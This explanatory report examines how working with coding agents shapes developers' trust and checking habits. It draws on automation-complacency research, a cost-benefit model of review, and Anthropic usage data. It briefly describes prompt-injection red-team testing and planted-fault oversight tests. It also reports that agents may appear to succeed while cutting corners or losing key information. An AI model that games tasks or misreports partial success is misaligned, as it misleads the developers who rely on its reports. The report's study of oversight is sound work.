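# How daily work with AI systems affects developers' trust in them and oversight of them

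## What developers are asked to oversee

Software developers now hand much of their programming to coding agents. These are AI models that write code and also take actions, such as running commands, editing files or using online services. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of respondents used agents in the 2025 survey of programmers by the website Stack Overflow, and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

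Much of the work left to developers is oversight, which means noticing, stopping and correcting what an AI system does wrong. Engineers at the companies that build AI models are in the same position, since agents write most of the code there too. Some of that code goes into a successor model, the next model the company trains, partly with the help of its current one. A fault an engineer lets through can therefore end up in a tool the same engineer later relies on.

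### One working day

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers for about 40 minutes each as they worked with their usual agents on tasks from their own projects. The day described below, set in October 2026, is fictional, but its steps come from those sessions and from how Claude Code works.

A developer has to move the company blog to a new database. They start by writing a short brief covering the situation, what counts as success, and what the agent must leave alone. The agent reads the code, runs a few commands to explore it, and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in its planning mode normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. In this case, the plan would delete the old tables on the same afternoon as the move, so the developer sends it back and approves a revised version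 that keeps them for a month.

The agent now begins to show permission prompts, messages in which it asks the user to allow a single action, such as installing a database driver, running a script or reading the file that holds the password. The firm has an Enterprise contract, so its sessions start in Manual mode, with a prompt before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. A developer on an individual or small-team plan would see far fewer prompts, because new sessions on those plans have started in "auto mode" since 14 August 2026, as Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode is a form of auto-approve, a setting in which an agent acts without asking a person about each step. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, screens actions and blocks those it rates as dangerous.

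Developers have little to do between prompts. Park and colleagues observed that some read the agent's reasoning and commands as they appeared, while others waited. One used the time to plan the next task, and another mentioned watching YouTube.

By three o'clock the agent has finished. The developer reads the diff (the line-by-line display of what changed), runs the tests and clicks through the blog. The dates on the posts are an hour off. The agent fixes them after a follow-up instruction, and the developer corrects a misspelt label by hand because that is quicker. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that colleagues normally review before anyone merges it. After a colleague looks it over, the developer merges it, then adds a line about time zones to the file of standing instructions that the agent reads before each task. If the blog breaks next week,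 the team can undo (revert) the change.

Some people see even less of the work in progress. In *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever*, Russo (2026), an engineering lead at the video company HeyGen, reports rarely opening a code file any more. Russo usually first sees the implementation in the pull request, and still reads the diff there.

### Actions, code and model

In the blog example, the prompts checked the agent's actions, and the diff and tests checked its code. Nothing that day checked whether the model is competent at this kind of work in general, or whether it behaves as its makers intend.

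An agent's actions need a separate check from its code, because a command can delete data or a file read can expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished code. The check has to happen before or during the action, and the developer has to do it unless a classifier does. Developers who review code carefully do not seem to review actions more carefully than others do. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among everyone else the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of the whole sample logged or audited what their agents did. The respondents were describing their own habits and the sample was not representative, so the exact percentages are somewhat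 uncertain. The comparison between the two habits is more reliable, because the same respondents answered both questions.

Developers check code after it is written, and several people can share the job. Traditionally, one developer wrote a change and a colleague reviewed it. *From Peer Review to Self-Review* points out that with agents, much of the first review happens between the agent and the developer who gave it the task. Tests, colleagues and AI reviewers may then check the code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 56% of respondents inspected diffs, 38% relied on automated tests, 21% on another developer and 12% on another AI tool.

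*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a much higher figure for machine review. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The LeadDev survey asked about the whole organisation and the other survey about a person's own practice, which may explain most of the gap. A company that sells AI code review also sponsored the LeadDev survey. Only 26% of the LeadDev respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the company runs AI reviewers on nearly all of its own pull requests, after code output per engineer grew 200% in a year.

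The company that trains a model and outside testers do most of the checking, at intervals and on particular versions. Before auto mode became the default, for example, Anthropic had the firm Trajectory Labs attack several models with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. With the extra safeguards switched off, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models. That rate is low, but it covers only one kind of failure, and Anthropic, which sells the models, commissioned and published the comparison. The tests did not measure what the same models do wrong when no outsider is attacking them.

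A working developer has no such test bench. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, most of them at one large technology company. One did not know which model ran behind the agent, because another team had set it up. The developers did have a record of results, and one described a growing sense of what the agent gets wrong and what it gets right almost every time. Developers can learn from a long run of good changes how competent an agent is at ordinary tasks, but they learn little about what the model would do with access that those tasks never give it.

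### Trust, reliance and their failures

The vocabulary for these problems comes from older research on autopilots, ships and industrial plants. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output without checking it fully. For example, a developer who merges the agent's database move after a glance is relying on the agent, even if they don't trust it to get the move right.

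Developers' trust in an AI tool often doesn't match how much they check its output, because workload and lack of time also affect what they do. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reports that more respondents to the 2025 Stack Overflow survey distrusted the accuracy of AI output than trusted it. Use of agents kept rising anyway. Asking developers whether they trust a tool is therefore a poor way to learn how much they check.

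Calibrated trust matches the system's reliability on the task at hand. A developer with calibrated trust might skim an agent's unit tests, which have been fine for months, but read every line of a script that deletes records, because two earlier deletion scripts went wrong. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They also consider how specific trust is, meaning whether it applies to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole.

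Developers may not adjust an agent's independence much from one activity to another. Wu and colleagues asked respondents to rate how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, from planning to documentation. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1%. The activity should matter more if people set an agent's freedom by what agents are good at. This evidence is only suggestive, because the remaining 70% of the variation includes each developer's own pattern across activities, mixed with measurement error.

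Lee and See also sort the information behind trust into performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). Daily coding gives developers frequent evidence of performance but little about process or purpose. Lee and See warn that trust based on only one of these can be volatile, so one bad failure may undo a year of confidence, whether or not that confidence was warranted.

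Too little trust is also a failure. Lee and See describe both kinds of error. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, while paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Similarly, a developer who rejects a correct security fix because an agent wrote it leaves the vulnerability in place. Needless checking of harmless formatting changes also takes time and attention away from riskier code, such as a payment system. Review time is already short. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code.

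Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real risk of failure warrants, so that failures get through. Suppose a developer supervising three agents has approved forty harmless permission prompts, then approves the forty-first without reading it, and the command wipes a directory. Looking away is not complacent in itself, and may be sensible if the agent is working on a throwaway copy. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

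Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead people to accept wrong advice. For example, an agent might call an unfamiliar library incorrectly, and the developer might merge the code without opening the library's documentation. It can also lead people to miss problems the system did not flag. If an AI reviewer marks three lines, the developer might fix those three without reading the line with the bug. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues admitted that they usually had to trust the model on libraries they had never used.

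### What familiarity might do

A developer who has used an agent for a year might check its work less than in the first week. One possible reason is that, after hundreds of harmless prompts and sound changes, they approve by reflex, even when a change is bad. Another is that the same experience has taught them where the model fails, so they can drop the pointless checks and keep the useful ones.

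Rubber-stamping and attentive review can look the same in review data. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their inline comments fell by 22%. Rubber-stamping would produce this pattern, but so would attentive review if the code got better, and all four agents in the data received updates during 2025.

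A trusting disposition does not necessarily mean that a person will miss faults, either. Lee and See cite a laboratory study in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant, while the comparison group detected only 18.7%. This is a single study, and its result surprised the field, but it is a reason not to infer from a person's attitude how many faults they will miss.

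Better evidence would have to come from measures on which the two accounts disagree:

| Measure | If familiarity dulls scrutiny | If familiarity teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on known faults | Falls with experience | Holds or rises, above all for faults typical of that model |
| Change within the same person | Checking thins out everywhere, risky work included | Checking moves from safe work to risky work |
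| Outcomes after release | More reverts and incidents per change | No more than before, for less effort |

A developer could learn to look for time-zone errors and also stop reading the rest of the code. They would then catch more of the familiar faults and fewer of the unfamiliar ones, so an average catch rate over all faults would hide the change.

The catch rate is the share of real faults or dangerous actions that a human or machine checker notices and stops. To measure it, researchers have to know where the faults are, so they usually plant them. Anthropic inserted one dangerous command into the prompts of each of 1,053 paid testers, who caught 13.6% of the commands. Researchers also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. To isolate the effect of familiarity, they must plant faults that are equally hard to spot in the first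 month and the twelfth.

Following the same people over time matters because experienced users may differ from beginners in more than experience; those who disliked agents may have stopped using them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracks the same developers for 28 months, from before most of them used AI until AI tools wrote most of their code. Such studies still need a comparison group. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) follows 669 developers from before to after agents arrived in their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in projects without agent activity. Awan attributes the changes to wider trends in software development. The developers with agents also tested slightly more than before.

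Outcomes after release come closest to what a company cares about, but the data on them is late and incomplete. A team reverts only the changes whose faults somebody notices. If an agent exposes a password while working but the merged code is fine, the team may never revert anything. Rates can also mislead when volume grows. If a team merges twice as many changes and the share of bad ones stays the same, its users encounter twice as many faults.

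## Why people watch reliable automation less closely

Long before coding agents existed, psychologists used flight simulators to study how people supervise automation. The researchers decided when the automation would fail, so they could directly measure how often people caught the failures. Most of them explain the results by where people direct their attention.

The same mechanism might affect a developer who is writing a design document while an agent upgrades a library in forty small services. The first ten upgrades are fine, so reading them has only delayed the document, which is due tomorrow. The developer starts to skim the upgrades and misses that, in the twenty-third, the agent removed a setting that makes the service retry failed payments. Nothing breaks that week, so this upgrade looks the same to the developer as the sound ones. Skimming seems to have done no harm, and the developer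 barely glances at the last ten.

### Failures in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the best-known of these studies. Across two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment, which had 24 participants, in more detail.

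Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the main ones at a set level, while software monitored four meters. A meter's pointer shifted from its normal position at sixteen unpredictable moments in every ten-minute block. The software usually detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected it in four seconds. When the software missed a fault, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. The program reset the pointer ten seconds after the fault began even if the participant had not responded, so a participant who was looking elsewhere had little sign of having missed anything.

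The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. They also warned that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

In one condition the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of these participants, and 9 of the 16 for the rest. In the other condition it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants in the two conditions therefore had the same number of faults to catch themselves, on average.

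The groups did not clearly differ in the first ten minutes, but they did after about 20. The group with varying reliability was soon catching more than 80% of the software's failures, while the group with constant reliability caught about a third over the whole experiment. For the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the monitoring software off, and the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

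Both groups had caught most faults when they monitored the meters by hand, so lack of ability does not explain the gap. The gap seems to arise only when people have other tasks to do at the same time. People whom Parasuraman and colleagues asked only to watch the meters detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

Within the constant group, participants whose software missed seven faults per block did no better than those whose software missed two, which does not fit the simple explanation that people pay less attention because failures are rare. Parasuraman and colleagues drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's proposal that people form a fixed view of a device early on and that each similar encounter reinforces it. On this account, the consistency of the software's performance affects attention more than the rarity of its failures. However, each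 subgroup had only a handful of people, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect of rarity.

The software in this experiment was also much less reliable than a pilot would accept. Even the better version missed one fault in eight. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. Participants with other tasks to do missed the failure more often when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

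In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants would catch a single failure across three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. Monitoring also got worse as people gained experience with the system, and it was poorest when the displays were mentally demanding to check. The 1992 report had found no effect of reliability. The most likely reason for the difference is that Bailey and Scerbo tested systems that almost never failed.

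In these studies, people trusted more reliable automation more and monitored it less. This does not prove that trust caused the lapses, because higher reliability may have caused both. In the dissertation behind the later paper, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) also found that people who reported more trust and more frequent use of automation monitored worse overall. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment that Lee and See cite, in which people who scored high on a complacency scale caught more failures than the comparison group.

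### Why attention moves away

Ten years before the simulator experiments, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people cannot do the job that automation leaves them. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch for anything the automation could not handle. Earlier studies of vigilance (the ability to watch for rare signals) had found that even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened.

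A plant can install an automatic alarm to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. An operator who has seen the alarm work for months will not watch it effectively. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them alert, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Even a perfectly attentive operator would have trouble. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions one by one as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable overall. If the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should decide which of its outputs to accept. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating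 for it until the fault is too large to control. (Bainbridge's argument about the loss of manual skill belongs with the question of what developers still understand.)

Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to displays on which very little happens and faults are unlikely. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected faults efficiently when they had only the meters to watch, but this does not necessarily contradict the limit, because the sessions lasted 30 minutes and the software left people to catch between two and seven of every ten faults.

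Researchers disagree about why people watch reliable automation less closely. Langer's idea suggests mindlessness, in which people stop thinking about a device that always behaves the same way. Grier (2003) argues instead that watching for rare signals is hard work, although people traditionally thought of it as tedious and undemanding. Signals typically make up only 2% to 5% of events in laboratory tests, and the share may be lower still in real jobs. If Grier is right, looking away saves effort even when it saves no time. According to the abstract of *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, researchers know well when complacency occurs but have lacked a strong psychological account of it.

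In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey tried to fit the findings into one model. In it, how readily a person's attention moves away from the automated task depends on the person (for example, their attitude to technology), their workload, and how reliable and consistent the automation is. When their attention moves away, they look at the underlying information less often, or look without taking it in. Usually the automation is right and nothing bad follows, which makes them readier to look away next time. If the automation is wrong and they find out, they trust it less and go back to checking it more.

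The model explains automation bias in the same way, except that the person's attention moves away from the evidence behind a recommendation.

The review's evidence that complacency affects experts comes largely from pilots and air traffic controllers, and researchers still dispute how far results from laboratory novices apply to experienced people at work. Simple practice does not cure complacency, which follows from the model, because practice with working automation only adds more uneventful outcomes. Practice with failures is different, and researchers have tested it as a remedy.

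The review also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that it affects both individuals and teams. A team lead's reminder to read the agent's output carefully will therefore probably do little by itself. The simulator participants had received a similar warning about their software, and the constant-reliability group still missed most of the software's failures.

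### When checking less is sensible

People who check a reliable system less may simply be using their time well. Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, objected in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be the fault of a badly designed system. They added that someone who divides attention perfectly among several tasks will still miss some failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency; researchers have to show that the operator checked less often than a sensible person would have.

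A simple calculation gives such a standard. Let *p* be the probability that a result contains a serious fault, *d* the chance that a check catches the fault, *L* the loss if the fault gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a check, the expected total is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, because the check costs something and still misses some faults. Checking lowers the total when

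*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes $10 of a developer's time and catches 60% of serious faults. If a fault would cost $1,000, checking saves money on average only if more than about 1.7% of results contain one. A developer with good reason to estimate the rate at 0.5% is right to skip the check. If a fault would cost $1 million, the threshold falls to one result in 60,000, so in practice checking is almost always worthwhile. A developer can therefore be sensible to skim a change to an internal dashboard but careless to do the same with the payment system.

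The value of a check depends on its quality as well as its cost. If a tired developer spends the same $10 but catches only 20% of faults, the fault rate above which checking is worthwhile rises from 1.7% to 5% when a missed fault costs $1,000. The developer may then be right that reading the code again is not worth the time, even though it would be worth a rested colleague's time.

The result also depends heavily on whose loss is counted. If only $200 of the $1,000 would fall on the developer, as lost time or reputation, and the rest on the employer and its customers, checking is worthwhile for the developer only above about 8%. Between 1.7% and 8%, the developer benefits from skipping a check that the company would want. Warning developers about complacency would not help in this case, because they have not misjudged the agent.

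Bainbridge cites a study in which people performed worse with computer help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

The simulator experiments set no penalty for missing a malfunction, so they cannot show directly that anyone checked too little. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply a standard for how much checking is enough. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a similar flight simulation and calculated which way had the lowest. The best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor in a way that carried a higher penalty, but became more efficient over time.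 Growing complacency should have made them less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

This weakens the usual reading of the experiments but doesn't fully excuse the participants. In the 1992 report, the group with varying reliability caught far more failures than the group with constant reliability, and did no worse on the joystick and fuel tasks. The constant-reliability group therefore gained no measurable benefit from watching the automation less closely. It may have saved effort, which would fit Grier's account, but whether that was worthwhile depends on how much a missed failure matters.

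### What a clean record proves

To use the formula, a developer has to estimate the fault rate from experience, which gives less information about rare faults than it seems to.

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its results, and a developer checks 300 of them and catches every mistake. The chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9%, so 300 clean results are only just enough to rule out a 1% mistake rate at the usual 95% confidence level. Real checks miss some mistakes, and if each check has a 60% chance of catching one, the developer will find none in 300 results from the same agent about 16% of the time. Finding none then rules out only mistake rates above about 1.7%.

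That is the threshold in the $1,000 example, so 300 clean checks are about enough to justify ending the checks in that case. The number of clean checks needed grows in proportion to the possible loss. The figures below again assume a $10 check that catches 60% of faults.

| Loss if a fault gets through | Checking pays if faults are more common than | Clean checks needed to rule out that rate |
|---|---|---|
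| $1,000 | 1 in 60 | About 300 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 600 | About 3,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 60,000 | About 300,000 |

No developer will personally check 300,000 database migrations, so one person's good experience, however long, cannot justify skipping the check for the most damaging faults. Skipping it would need another justification, such as a test designed to provoke the fault or a backup that reduces the loss.

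The calculation also assumes that the tasks are alike and that the agent stays the same. But a provider may update the model behind the agent, or the developer may start using the agent on an older, messier codebase. Tan and colleagues describe "silent reliability degradation", in which automation gets worse without any signal and people have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while they work. After an update, a developer's 300 earlier clean results are weaker evidence of the agent's reliability.

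Unchecked results give almost no evidence about hidden faults. If 5% of serious faults become visible without a check, for instance by crashing the service within a month, then 300 unchecked results without visible trouble exclude only serious fault rates above about 20%. If a fault never becomes visible on its own, such as a customer record that the wrong people can read, the 300 results exclude nothing, because the developer would see no trouble even if the agent made the mistake every time.

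Agents are likely to produce faults that are hard to notice. According to Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), an agent that appears to succeed may have only partly succeeded, for example because it lost track of key information or cut corners to finish the task.

A near miss on an English railway shows how people infer safety from an uneventful result. On 14 May 2015, a team of track workers near Doncaster walked back from their site while trains were still running. They had done the same thing earlier that day without incident and, according to Aerossurance's account of the official investigation, assumed there would be no problem after lunch. All they had learned from the earlier walk was that no train had come during those few minutes.

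Besides catching faults, a check gives the developer evidence of how reliable the agent is, a benefit the formula leaves out. A developer who stops checking altogether may have made a reasonable decision on the evidence at the time, but will get very little new evidence that could correct it. If they also count each week without a visible fault as another success, they will grow more confident without learning more about the fault rate. Occasionally checking a randomly chosen result would avoid this with little effort.

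### From cockpits to code

Daily work with coding agents has both of the conditions that mattered most in the simulator. Serious faults are rare among many sound results, and developers have other things to do while the agent works. One participant in Park and colleagues' study used the waiting time to plan the next task. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to office workers who monitor AI agents and step in when something goes wrong. The question of who notices a broken alarm also applies to developers, since one who relies on a test suite or a classifier to flag problems may not notice that a test has stopped running.

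A fault in code can be much harder to see than a fault in the simulator, where anyone who looked at the right meter could see that the pointer was out of place. People who gave the simulator their undivided attention therefore caught nearly everything, but a developer can read every line of a faulty change and still approve it. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) explains part of the reason. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it, or the change will not work. When an agent's change has already passed the automated tests, nothing forces the reviewer to understand the code, and reviewers may believe they understand it when they don't. Language models also produce code that looks plausible even when it is wrong. Attention alone would therefore help a developer less than it helped people in the simulator, and Bailey and Scerbo's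 finding that people monitor demanding displays worst is probably more relevant to code review.

Code, however, does not disappear after ten seconds, so a developer who was distracted in the morning can reread the change in the afternoon, run it on a copy of the data or ask a colleague to look. Automated tests make checking easier, and an easy revert limits the damage from a missed fault. If reverting cuts the loss in the earlier example from $1,000 to $100, a $10 check is worth its cost only when at least about 17% of results are faulty, so a light look at a small, reversible change can be reasonable.

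The actions an agent takes while it works are closer to those in a cockpit, because they take effect immediately. If a command deletes a live database or sends a password to an outside server, reverting the code afterwards doesn't restore the data or make the password secret again.

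## How delegation grows with experience

In the simulator experiments, researchers set how much the software did and participants chose only how closely to watch it, whereas developers choose both. After a good month with an agent, a developer may skim its work, and may also give it harder tasks, let it run longer or switch off its permission prompts. Much of the evidence about these choices comes from Anthropic, which can analyse how people use Claude Code and has studied both its staff and its customers.

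### From easily checked tasks to harder ones

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff sessions with Claude Code from February and August that year.

Staff tended to delegate work that was easy to check, self-contained, boring or disposable, such as temporary debugging code. They also delegated tasks in areas they knew little about if the tasks seemed simple. They kept high-level design for themselves, as well as decisions that depended on knowing the organisation. Many described delegating harder tasks over time.

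One engineer compared this with getting used to Google Maps. At first they used it only for routes they didn't know, much as they asked Claude for database queries in a language they didn't know but wrote their own Python. Later they used it for routes they knew except for the last mile. Now they use it even for their daily commute, and if it suggests a different way, they trust that it has considered all the options.

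In this account, the engineer stops checking the kind of work they are best able to check. An engineer who knows Python can spot a strange function, just as someone who drives a road every day can tell when a suggested turn is odd. But the driver finds out within the hour whether the route worked, while a fault in code may stay hidden for months.

Some of the engineer's colleagues instead used Claude mainly in areas they knew well, so that they could verify the output. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a very talented junior engineer. Only someone with experience would have recognised the problem. Delegating unfamiliar tasks because they look simple is risky, since a person who doesn't know an area may misjudge which tasks are simple.

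The transcripts show how far delegation moved in six months:

| Staff sessions with Claude Code | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human turns (messages from the person) per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Longest run of tool calls without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Estimated task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Share of use for implementing new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Share of use for code design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

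By August, the agent was taking about twice as many actions in a row, such as editing a file or running a command, on harder tasks than in February, and the person was writing a third fewer messages. Design work grew from a negligible share of use in February to a tenth by August, even though staff said they kept design work for themselves. Several said the boundary between what they delegated and what they kept was changing. The models also improved between the two months, so people may have stepped in less because there was less to correct.

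In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, more than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. This was the lowest of five bands, so it included both people who would delegate nothing and people who would delegate almost a fifth of their work. The survey didn't define "fully delegate", so some respondents may have taken it to mean no checking, and others light checking. On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, so they evidently thought that much of what they did with Claude still needed their attention. The figures don't measure how much attention they gave it.

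A later survey gives higher numbers. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could handle. About 33% said 30–60%, 14% said 60–90%, and 4% thought Claude could do their whole job. About half therefore chose 30% or more, which is less than the headline suggests. The respondents were customers in many kinds of work, and a person who thinks AI can handle a task may still intend to check the result, so the two surveys don't show that trust has grown.

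The staff survey was not anonymous, since its first question asked for the respondent's name. Employees may have wanted to praise the company's product and had a reason to describe themselves as careful. Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered a post in the company's chat channels and 64 were among the 207 people the researchers contacted directly. The interviewees were the first 53 to respond. People with strong views about Claude, including those who worried about losing their own skills, were probably more likely to take part.

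The transcripts avoid these problems, but they are old for this field. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, cites Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Staff who merge that much code probably work differently from those Anthropic interviewed in August 2025.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

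Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers customers as well as staff. Among users in the study who opened a Claude Code account after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent partway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, but not approving every action.

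The longest turns also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

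Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This pattern is consistent with calibrated trust, with people intervening less because the agent needed less help. However, Claude itself judged each task's difficulty and success from the transcripts. If neither the agent nor the user noticed a fault during the session, Claude could easily have counted the task as a success.

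### Whether oversight weakens or changes form

The rise in auto-approve sessions from 20% to 40% doesn't measure how closely developers supervise the agent. A developer who turns off permission prompts might still follow the agent's output and interrupt it, or might leave it unattended. Anthropic uses interruptions to distinguish these cases, but they are weaker evidence than they seem.

Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt. Anthropic describes interruptions as happening mid-execution, so it presumably doesn't count refusals. Suppose a new user refuses 10 prompts and interrupts 5 times in 100 turns, then switches to auto-approve and interrupts 9 times in the next 100. The interruptions have almost doubled, but the user now stops the agent 9 times instead of 15. (These refusals are invented; Anthropic did not publish the real number alongside the interruption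 rates.)

The share of turns that users interrupt also depends on how long the turns are. If an experienced user's typical turn contains nearly twice as many actions as a beginner's, a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns means the same number of interruptions per action.

People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with oversight. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% share holds for experienced users, they stop the agent to inform or correct it in about 3 turns out of 100. The study did not measure how many turns needed such an interruption or whether people interrupted at the right moments.

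Both rates are also averages over many users. The users who auto-approve most may not be the ones who interrupt most, so a growing group could be leaving the agent alone while another watches it more actively.

### Who is still there after 750 sessions

None of these accounts was more than five months old when Anthropic published its study, so a user needed about five sessions a day, including weekends, to reach 750. The most experienced users were therefore unusually heavy users, and many of them may have wanted an independent agent from the start. People who disliked giving up control may have left after 30 sessions, which would raise the auto-approve rate among those who remained even if nobody changed a setting.

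This is more plausible because, as Wu and colleagues found, the freedom developers give agents depends more on the developer than on the activity. A change in which developers remain could therefore substantially change the average freedom they give agents.

By their 750th session, users also have newer models and a better product than they had at their tenth. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's defaults pushed beginners towards approving each action. Now that Anthropic has made auto mode the default on most plans, a high share of sessions without approval prompts would no longer show that users had learned to trust the agent.

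Interruptions by customers rose while interventions by staff fell, although Anthropic measured the two differently. It interprets the rise as a sign of active monitoring and the fall as a sign that the agent improved. Both explanations may be right, but if a rise and a fall can each be a good sign, researchers can't judge the quality of oversight from these counts alone.

### Expertise and supervision

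Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, offers better support for the idea that oversight changes form. In an average session, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. A prompt from a user it rated as a novice led to about 5 actions, while one from a user it rated as an expert led to about 12.

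The experts did not seem careless. Of their sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, 15% still ended in success that Anthropic could verify, for example through passing tests, compared with 4% for novices. People who know a subject well can apparently delegate more of it and still recover better when the agent goes wrong.

There are two reasons for caution. After the researchers adjusted for the kind of work, its value and several other factors, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only about 9% more actions, or roughly 40% in all. Much of the raw difference therefore comes from what experts work on. The expertise rating also depends partly on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, so to some extent Anthropic classified people as experts because they supervised well.

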